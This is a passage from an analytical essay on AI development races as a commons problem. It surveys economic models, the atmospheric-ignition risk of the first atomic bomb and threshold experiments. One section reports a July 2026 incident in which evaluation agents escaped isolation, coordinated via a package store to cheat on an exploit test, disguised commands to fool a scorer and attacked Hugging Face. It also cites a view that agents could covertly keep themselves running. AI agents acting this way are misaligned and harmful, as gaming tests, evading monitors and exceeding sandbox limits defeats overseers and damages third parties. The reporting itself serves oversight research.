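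Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5% to 10%. If the labs' leaders believe something similar, the comparison with pollution fits the race better than it does in the baseline. But Gan expects the risk in a full-speed takeoff to be higher, since the survey estimates also cover futures in which AI develops slowly or never becomes that advanced.

The speed of the takeoff also affects how labs divide their computing power. If the takeoff took only 9 months at full speed, each month would be more dangerous, and rushing through it would reduce labs' exposure more. With κ unchanged, racing labs would then put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most possible with 5% reserved for safety.

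Extra safety research reduces the risk less than it otherwise would, because labs respond by going faster. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, racing labs would put the other 75% into capability research and leave none for customers. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule with the same share devoted to safety, it would be 4%.

### More labs and shared findings

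In Gan's model, more competition makes the race more dangerous, although economists usually welcome it. Each new lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from, and it reduces the share of the total hazard that each lab bears.

| Number of labs | V required by a racing lab, per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
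| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a similar conclusion in another way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more into speed and less into safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe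 caused by a rival would harm them even if they didn't race.

In the same model, the popular proposal to limit the labs' computing power would not always make the race safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can make the race safer when there are few firms, because each can spend more on safety as well as speed, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda recommending both fewer competitors and more support for those that remain.

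Gan also considers a race in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, so the prize no longer rewards speed. The externality also disappears, because each lab's research advances the whole industry, which raises the hazard and brings the payoff closer in the same proportion. A lab that weighs the hazard against the payoff therefore reaches the same decision as it would under the common rule, V ≥ r.

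If labs released their findings late or kept some research private, some of the competition would return. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The catastrophe Gan considers is an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, rather than a terrorist who uses published research to build a weapon. Anyone worried mainly about misuse would therefore think publishing the research is worse than letting the race continue.

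### One lab slows down

A cautious lab can slow down without waiting for an agreement. Gan calculated what happens if one of the three labs slows down and the other two respond in their own interest.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share of its rivals | Risk if one lab restrains itself | Risk if all three use that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
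| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, the lone lab achieves 27% to 30% of what a common rule would. That is close to its share of the industry. Most of the danger remains because two other labs are still racing.

The rivals slow down a little, which is the opposite of carbon leakage. With one competitor almost out, each of the others has about a one-in-two chance of winning instead of one in three, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe and gains proportionally less from another month's lead. But in the baseline they would hardly react to a small slowdown, and with a smaller prize they would speed up. The model also omits the possibility of rivals hiring the restrained lab's researchers or renting its chips, either of which would make restraint less effective.

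Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reached a more hopeful result. According to the University of Chicago, they found that if one firm credibly commits to caution, its rivals should also slow down, and all of them can end up better off. In both models, then, a cautious lab has some reason to act alone, but in Gan's figures the benefit is too small to replace a rule for everyone.

### When rivals can watch each other

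In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed and keeps it, but real labs can slow down, see what their rivals do and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The hazard depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it is zero if that firm stays level with it.

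A firm's profit grows with its own progress at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. Full speed is 1, and safety advances at a slower speed g. Suppose the firms face a constant hazard λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety. If both slow to g, each loses (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth and avoids λ. If a leader slows alone while a rival behind it keeps racing, the leader loses (1 − g)α, since the rival's progress reduces its profit whether or not it slows.

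One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the two losses at 0.5 and 1:

| Hazard | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both prefer racing, and no lasting joint slowdown holds |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Both racing and slowing down together can last |
| Above 1 | Slowing down can last, but racing at all times cannot |

Between the two limits, the race resembles a stag hunt. Both firms prefer a joint slowdown, but neither wants to slow down if the other will race regardless. This range has width (1 − g)β, so it exists only because one firm's progress hurts the other. Below the lower limit, both firms want to race, so they have no conflict with each other, but people who would suffer from a catastrophe and earn none of the profits might still object.

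In this arrangement, the trailing firm always races, and the leader may pause to let it catch up. Only the leader's position affects the hazard, so the follower adds no danger by closing the gap. A tonne of emissions, by contrast, does the same harm whether the emitter is small or large. A leader that pauses still gives up its lead, and it prefers to keep racing if safety is too far behind.

Secrecy can make cheating tempting again. Labs often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices. With g = 0.5, six months of secrecy gives it a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Where slowing down depends on the threat of a renewed race, long secrecy makes cheating worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the labs to shorten the time that progress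 stays hidden.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race riskier. In their model, teams could use what they knew about a rival only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Firms that move repeatedly can also use that information to punish cheating. Labs can change course from month to month, so the newer result probably describes them better, at least until one of them is too close to winning for punishment to matter.

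At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats these answers as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. A player in a stag hunt has the same preference, though neither man had to act on his.

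In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm worries that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster. If trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race to the end. If trust is high, an endless race between two sensible firms becomes very unlikely. Better monitoring can backfire when trust is moderate, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's stop can wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster monitoring solves this problem, because a firm that stops knows the other will soon follow.

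### Laggards that gamble

Whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one depends on how the trailing side behaves. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states developing a risky technology. Each can use it now or wait until its scientists understand it better. The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, where e again measures enmity. If there is a disaster, both states get −1.

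Suppose a laggard will certainly lose unless it uses its technology now, which would give it a 20% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If e is 0.8, the chance of winning adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to its expected payoff. A disaster is only 0.2 worse than losing, so the risk of one subtracts 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the laggard uses the technology. If e is 0.2, the chance of winning adds 0.04 and the risk of disaster subtracts 0.08, so the laggard waits.

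A laggard with almost no chance of winning tends to give up, however strong its enmity. A laggard is dangerous when it is hostile and just capable enough to win by cutting corners on safety. It may become more careful if it catches up, because it can then compete using technology it understands. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, a wide gap is safer than a tie.

On this account, American efforts to hold back Chinese AI could make the race safer if they left China too far behind to compete, but more dangerous if they left it close enough to gamble. Stafford and colleagues caution against using their model to choose which side to help. They think it may work better to reduce enmity, which never increases the risk in the model.

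Partial improvements in safety can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example, states avoid the most powerful version of the technology when each use carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, they use the most powerful version they have at every stage of the race. Like Gan's labs, they give up some of the added safety to go faster.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. In the experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more money, but also a growing risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players' early choices, their opponent's behaviour and their fear of falling behind helped explain who took risks, beyond their general taste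 for risk. The players endangered only themselves, so the experiment tests how competition affects risk-taking when there is no externality. People playing for small sums may also behave differently from companies or governments.

### How large the prize is

In Gan's model, the outcome depends heavily on how much labs value coming first. If a head start helped half as much, labs would use 8% of their computing power for capability research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. Reducing the winner's share of the industry's value from 50% to 25% would have almost the same effect. If a head start helped twice as much, labs would use 95% of their computing power for capability research, and the risk would rise to 81%.

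Part of the prize is commercial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. But customers can switch when a better model appears, and coming second can be an advantage because the follower learns from the leader's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may delay products to benefit from rivals' experiments, although a strong enough first-mover advantage makes them release too early.

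The best argument that the prize for coming first is very large is that AI can speed up AI research. Labs in Gan's model take about 15 months to get halfway through the takeoff and only three more to finish, so a rival three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished. That small head start would be extremely valuable if the leader could use it to gain lasting control over markets or weapons. Otherwise, the rival would have the same technology three months later.

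*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. It also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a state that speeds up to secure the prize may create the competition it fears. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power. If it mainly spreads that power, the first country to build AGI would gain a brief advantage but then face a more dangerous world.

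The atomic bomb was a similar prize. The United States had a monopoly on it for four years but did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. An AI leader might have more success in stopping a rival if its systems could disable the rival's data centres without starting a war, but nobody has shown that they could.

Labs and governments act on the prize they expect and on how much they fear someone else will win it. Stafford and colleagues note that the United States developed the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was building one. Germany never came close to succeeding, and it had surrendered two months before the first American test.

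## Gradual harm and a single catastrophe

Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to global warming, whereas the failure that many AI researchers fear most would come all at once, from a single system at a single lab. Scientists faced a similar danger during the Second World War, when the Americans racing Germany to the atomic bomb had to judge whether the first explosion might kill everyone on Earth.

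### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb programme, that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to make light atoms fuse. If nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea began to fuse, the heat released might set off fusion in the air or water next to it, and the reaction would spread around the planet. Compton later wrote that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk that.

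Physicists at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Fusion can spread through the air only if each newly heated patch gains more energy from it than it loses. Most of the loss is radiation from hot electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Where the physicists lacked measurements, they assumed the most dangerous value they thought possible. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, at about 1.6, at temperatures beyond the reach of any bomb then planned. When they wrote up the calculation in 1946, they still thought further work was highly desirable because the problem was complex and good experiments were lacking.

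Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck, in an interview published in 1959, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so a few scientists and officials accepted the risk on behalf of about 2.3 billion people, almost none of whom knew about the bomb. But according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists already knew that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets in July 1945 on whether the first test would wipe out life on Earth.

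The economist Mattias Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, calls the precision of Compton's figure "pure fantasy". Any one model of the explosion predicts either that the air will burn or that it won't, so the uncertainty is about whether the physicists chose the right model. The designers of the Castle Bravo test later chose a wrong one. Polborn suggests that 1% might have been more realistic.

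A three-in-a-million chance of killing 2.3 billion people means 6,900 deaths on average, fewer than Sakharov expected from one megaton exploded in the air. A 1% chance means 23 million. Neither average includes the later generations who would never be born, and nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

Polborn's 1% is also a guess, and probably too high for this case, because the Los Alamos physicists made pessimistic assumptions wherever they were uncertain. AI developers have no comparable calculation to show whether a more capable system will stay under control, so their estimates of the risk are personal judgements.

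### Competing up to an unknown limit

In Polborn's model, developers compete using a technology that might "blow up". Each chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its own version. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but loosening them past a limit that nobody knows in advance causes a catastrophe for everyone.

The risk depends only on the least restricted version. A developer that is more careful than its rivals makes nobody safer and is less likely to win, so it loosens its restrictions until they match its rivals'. All the developers therefore end up at the same level of restriction, even if some fear catastrophe much more than others. The lowest risk they can sustain depends on the developer that most wants to win.

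In Polborn's numerical example, a developer would accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for a 10% chance of winning. The table shows the lowest risk that can last, calculated from Polborn's formula for a weak and a strong contest. A developer whose technology is 10% stronger than a rival's has 1.3 times the rival's chance of winning in the weak contest and 17 times the rival's chance in the strong one.

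| Number of developers | Risk in the weak contest | Risk in the strong contest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

The developers could also do much worse by all dropping their restrictions completely. That outcome can always last, because a developer has no reason to keep its restrictions when none of the others do.

In Polborn's model the race is most dangerous with two rivals, whereas Gan found that each extra lab makes it more dangerous. A lab in Gan's model adds only its share of the industry's hazard, but a developer in Polborn's that goes beyond the others creates all of the extra risk, and risks its own life however many rivals it has. With more rivals, a small lead is also less likely to decide the contest. Polborn later co-wrote a model with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which more firms mean less safety, so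 these results are a poor guide to how many labs there should be.

### Adding up separate risks

If n labs each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Risk at each lab | Total risk with five labs | Total risk with four labs | Reduction if one lab stops |
|---|---|---|---|
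| 2% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 1.8 percentage points |
| 20% | 67.2% | 59.0% | 8.2 percentage points |
| 50% | 96.9% | 93.8% | 3.1 percentage points |

Small risks add up much as emissions do. If five labs each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is almost 10%, even though each lab can think of its own risk as negligible. A lab that stops removes nearly all of the risk it was adding.

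If each lab has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, a lab that stops lowers the total risk by only 3.1 percentage points, because another lab would very probably have caused one anyway. Its leaders could reasonably conclude that stopping alone achieves little.

If one of the five labs stops, the chance of survival doubles from 3.1% to 6.3%. The probability of catastrophe levels off as risks accumulate because it can't exceed 100%, but the underlying hazards keep adding up in full. If four of the labs stopped one after another, each would double the chance of survival. At such high risks, one lab's restraint does little mainly because the other labs still pose so much danger. This supports a common rule and is a poor reason for any lab to carry on.

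Research on dangerous pathogens resembles this pattern of separate small risks. In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Such work may help scientists recognise a dangerous strain in nature, and it brings them publications and grants, but a single escape could start a pandemic. In 2014 the public health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each such laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance a year of starting one. At the higher figure, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 9.5% chance of starting at least one pandemic.

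Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, thought this estimate was far too high. The US government paused funding for some of the research in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017, with extra review of new proposals. It could impose the pause quickly because many of the laboratories depended on public grants. AI labs get most of their money from investors and customers.

The formula assumes that each lab's risk is independent of the others'. The risk of igniting the atmosphere was different because it depended on the same fact about nature for every bomb, namely whether air can burn. The first bomb would have ignited the atmosphere if that were possible, so later bombs added no risk. If five labs share a 2% risk in this way, the total risk is 2%, not 9.6%, and one lab stopping does not reduce it.

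AI labs probably lie between these extremes. They differ in how carefully they test and isolate their systems, but they use similar training methods, and some failures appear at all of them. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, has documented dozens of cases of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Shared flaws limit what one lab's restraint can achieve, but they also allow labs to learn from each other's failures.

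### Known and unknown thresholds

Greenhouse gases may also do some of their harm suddenly. A threshold is a level of accumulated harm beyond which damage jumps, such as the point at which an ice sheet starts to collapse and can't recover. Economists have used laboratory games to test whether the prospect of crossing a threshold makes people cooperate.

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment in which 30 groups of six students played a game. Each player had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it. Five of ten groups reached the target when that risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none of ten when it was 10%.

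A fair share was €20, which left a player with €20 if the group succeeded. With a 10% risk, players who paid nothing would keep €36 on average, so failure made financial sense. With a 90% risk, they would keep only €4 on average, but half of the groups still failed.

Milinski's students knew exactly how much they had to collect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how precisely players knew the threshold. They divided 500 students at a German university into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group's total fell below the threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, players announced how much they would give, but these pledges were not binding.

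The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version. The second column shows a player's average loss from holding back one €1 chip when the group would otherwise have given enough to be safe.

| Threshold, in chips | Player's own loss from holding back a €1 chip | Result for ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | 8 avoided catastrophe | 98% |
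| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 1 had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

If the threshold is exactly 150, holding back the last chip saves €1 but causes a loss of €15, so nobody gains by cheating a group that is about to succeed. Everyone paying nothing can also be a stable outcome, because no player can reach the threshold alone. The game is therefore a stag hunt, and the players need only trust one another. In such a case, Barrett wrote in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

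If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, withholding one chip adds a 1% chance of the €15 loss, or €0.15 on average. The player also misses the €0.05 return, for a total loss of €0.20. Across all ten players, the loss is €2. This meets both conditions for a commons problem, because the €1 the player keeps is more than the player's own loss but less than the group's.

Cooperation can last if the range is no wider than 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. The students did not know this formula, but their behaviour changed between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, as it predicts.

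Uncertainty about the size of the loss harms cooperation much less. Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports that players still cooperated when they did not know how much they could lose. A player who might lose €10 or €20 still has good reason to spend the last €1 needed if it will certainly prevent the loss.

The experiments suggest that governments are on the wrong side of the dividing line. Barrett and Dannenberg cite evidence that the polar ice sheets collapsed in the past when carbon dioxide was somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. The concentration is now above 420, and no one knows how much further it can rise before the ice sheets collapse again.

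Scientists know even less about a threshold for AI. They don't agree on which abilities would let a system escape human control, let alone how close today's models are to having them. The experiments suggest that rivals who don't know where the threshold is will each take one more step, because any single step is unlikely to cause the catastrophe.

But the formula also depends on how much people stand to lose. If the students had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, cooperation could have lasted even with a threshold range of 100 to 200. Lab leaders who think a catastrophe would kill them might hold back even if they know little about the threshold. A large prize for coming first makes this less likely, because a lab gives up more by holding back.

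### Does cooperation get easier with time?

In *Why AGI is not like climate change*, the blogger act65 (2025) argues that most global problems become easier to solve as they go on. Disputes over fishing and emissions start as prisoner's dilemmas. As the damage becomes visible and countries deal with one another repeatedly, they gain less from cheating, and the disputes become stag hunts.

act65 expects no such change in the race to AGI. Using AI doesn't deplete it, rivals can't see inside one another's labs, and the first to succeed might win for good before anyone gets a second round. Even joint caution would leave each competitor with only its second-best outcome, because each would rather win alone.

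The argument describes fishing better than it describes climate change. Overfishing leaves less for everyone to catch, including those who cheat, but a country gains about as much from burning coal in a warmer atmosphere. Worsening damage could still change a country's decision if it raised the country's own loss from each additional tonne emitted. On Bilal and Känzig's conventional figures, that loss would have to rise from $22 to more than $80 for the United States, and most countries bear a much smaller share of the damage.

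Climate negotiations offer little evidence that countries cooperate more as gradual harm becomes easier to see. Governments have met under the UN climate convention for more than 30 years, and the damage has become more visible in that time, yet the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice.

Playing repeatedly does not guarantee cooperation either. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested 40 groups of six in a ten-round game like Milinski's. Each player had $40 and would lose 90% of what remained if the group fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest at first knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of them got an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

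| What groups knew about the threshold | Average total contributed | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

After each round, players could see what everyone else had given. In groups without a warning, contributions fell over the game. The broad warning had no clear effect. The precise warning raised contributions in the second half, but with only ten groups in each version, the rise in the success rate from 30% to 70% could be due to chance. Only 20% of the groups that got the precise warning gave the $132 needed to guarantee safety.

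A decisive victory in the AI race would leave no further round, as act65 argues, but several rounds may come before it. Labs release new models every few months, and in Gan's model the hazard accumulates from month to month. Rivals have time to watch one another and respond, although they may not know which round will be the last.

act65 also describes a way out of the dilemma. A lab can enjoy the prize only if it controls what it has built, and racing makes that less likely. If every competitor believed that the winner would probably lose control, winning alone would look much less attractive, and the race would become a stag hunt. In a fishery, the empty nets do the persuading. In AI, researchers would need to show people that the danger is real before the worst happens.

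### The July 2026 warning

OpenAI supplied some of that evidence by accident. In July 2026 it was testing whether its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of agents on the tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of the tasks were impossible.

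About 1,200 agents began communicating through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week and divided up the work of cheating on the test. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, METR, 2026).

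The agents had already worked out the answers. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they got them, and most of the attackers seem to have been looking for information about that scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent disguised at least one command as another.

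Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the material. OpenAI could also remove unpublished information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

The problem had been growing for two months. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training. An OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't understand their significance. Engineers rebuilt the software store, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were communicating again. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after an alert about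 unusual activity on its own systems. Monitoring software that OpenAI already used elsewhere would have triggered an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This history supports only part of act65's argument. The failure grew in stages, and people had several chances to stop it. But nobody outside the company could see those stages, whereas anyone can measure carbon dioxide in the air.

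OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In response, it paused part of its training for two weeks, isolated its tests more tightly and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing for its investigation alone had cost $4 million to $15 million.

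OpenAI also delayed a new model, Astra, because of its hacking ability, though Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier lab slowed one of its own models over such concerns. By December the public could use a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

A lab in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not have paused alone for the sake of others, but OpenAI had its own reasons to pause because the agents had broken into its research systems as well as another company's. Its competitors were harmed less. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, before the incident.

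Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a good sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that labs should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, without committing to a fixed delay. Axios doubted that market pressure would allow this for long.

The employees' appeal for a way to slow AI came a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The timing may have helped it attract signatures, but the employees give a different reason for the appeal in the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They say companies may be close to automating AI research.

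The July incident was a broad warning, the kind that had no clear effect in the threshold experiments. It showed that agents could escape from a test and cooperate on a large scale, but not how much more capable they would have to become before people could no longer stop them. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks the attack was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra describes the next step as a group of agents that secretly keeps itself running inside an AI company, and expects agents to be capable of this within six months.

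That is one person's judgement, and there is no agreed way to measure how close a break-in is to a takeover. Cotra's concern about future warnings has stronger evidence behind it. The agents in July disguised their commands to fool an automated scorer but made little effort to hide from people. The same methods could mislead human investigators, so a more dangerous group of agents might leave no clear warning.

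## Is the AI race a commons problem at all?

Not everyone accepts that the AI race is a commons problem. Some writers think labs already have all the reason they need to be careful, because the head of a lab that lost control of a powerful AI might die along with everyone else, whereas the owner of a factory that poisons a river can live upstream. Others argue that slowing down would cause more deaths than it prevented, that the race is a different kind of game, or that there is no catastrophe to avoid.

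### A danger the racers share

*What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the race to AGI a "powerful coordination problem". Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, disagreed in the comments. He argued that a catastrophe would kill the developers and wipe out their billions of dollars in shares, while the main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical advances, would reach everyone and not just the lab that finished first. Each lab, on this view, already weighs much the same gains and losses as humanity does. Barnett called the dispute "epistemic, not game-theoretic" because he thought that if some labs go faster than others would like, they must disagree about the size of the risk.

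A commenter in another online discussion, *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, similarly argued that nobody gains much from being the one who sets off an age of abundance, and that reducing the danger is in each person's interest whatever others do.

Barnett drew on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. The planner stops when more growth no longer justifies more danger. But the model has only one decision-maker and so no coordination problem, which means it can't show that several rivals would make the same choice.

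People who reply to Barnett usually accept that the developers would die too, and ask how much of the total loss the developers take into account. Americans typically want about $10,000 to accept an extra 1-in-1,000 chance of death, which economists express as $10 million per life. The table applies that figure to an action that raises the risk of human extinction by one percentage point.

| Who decides | Lives counted | Loss they count |
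|---|---|---|
| A selfish founder | 1 | $100,000 |
| A company that cares about its staff and their families | 10,000 | $1 billion |
| A US government that cares about all its residents | 340 million | $34 trillion |
| Someone who cares about everybody alive | 8.2 billion | $820 trillion |

A founder who expected to make more than $100,000 from the action would go ahead. The company would need to expect more than $1 billion, which is a thirty-thousandth of the market Anthropic advertised to investors. These dollar figures are rough, because people ask for far more money per unit of risk when the risk is large, and billionaires can afford to value their lives highly. The proportions are more reliable, because this company counts only one life in 820,000, whatever a life is worth.

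The objection is stronger when applied to governments. The United States would suffer only 4% of the deaths, a smaller share than it bears of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but $34 trillion is roughly its annual economic output. A government that believed the risk was real could have good reason to hold back out of self-interest.

Barnett's explanation can also be tested. A lab that thinks the danger is small has no reason to want anyone to slow down, whereas a lab caught in a coordination problem would ask for a limit on everyone and keep going at full speed until it got one. The lab employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" come close to the second case, since they called for a way to slow everyone down while their companies carried on training. But many of their colleagues didn't sign, so disagreement about risk may still explain some of the racing.

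### When the shared risk cancels out

Tan (2026; first version December 2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even the prospect of a large disaster won't frighten everybody into waiting. The paper describes a "suicide region" in which rivals release a dangerous AI even though they expect to lose by it.

Two rivals each decide when to release AGI. Releasing it costs I. With probability π the system is safe and produces value V, of which the rival gets a share S. Otherwise both sides suffer a disaster of size D.

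- The side that goes first expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- The side that lets its rival go first expects SπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a side compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, regardless of the size of the disaster.

For example, suppose the system is worth 10, costs 1 to release and is safe 80% of the time, and the winner takes everything.

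| Size of disaster | Going first | Letting the rival go first | Neither releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +1 | −6 | 0 |
| 100 | −13 | −20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −193 | −200 | 0 |

Going first is always better than going second by 7. A disaster of 100 or 1,000 puts both sides in the suicide region, where going first is still better even though it loses on average. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive if its threat of retaliation is credible, and where a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

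The last column, which Tan's timing condition leaves out, shows that the size of the disaster matters. With a disaster of 100, a side that could count on its rival to wait would get 0 by waiting and −13 by going first, so it would wait, which makes the game a stag hunt. With a disaster of 30, it would gain 1 by going first and its rival would lose 6, which is an ordinary commons problem. In this example, a side has no incentive to go first against a waiting rival once the disaster is larger than 35.

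Tan's result applies when a side already expects its rival to release. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race is under way, so each side should assume the other will accelerate. In an earlier RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, the sides choose before the race begins, and a large enough danger can make joint restraint stable.

The cancellation also requires that the risk is the same whoever goes first and that stepping aside does not reduce it. Suppose a rival that no longer felt hurried would raise its chance of building a safe system from 80% to 90%. If a disaster means a loss of 100, the side that stepped aside would then have an expected loss of 10 instead of 20, which is less than the expected loss of 13 from going first.

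If a side instead believes that its rival is careless, the danger gives that side a reason to go faster. If the rival's system is safe only 70% of the time, letting the rival go first means an expected loss of 30, and the advantage of going first grows from 7 to 17. Tan calls the extra 10 a "saviour premium". The premium grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most afraid of AI can have the strongest motive to build it first, if they also think they are the most careful. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

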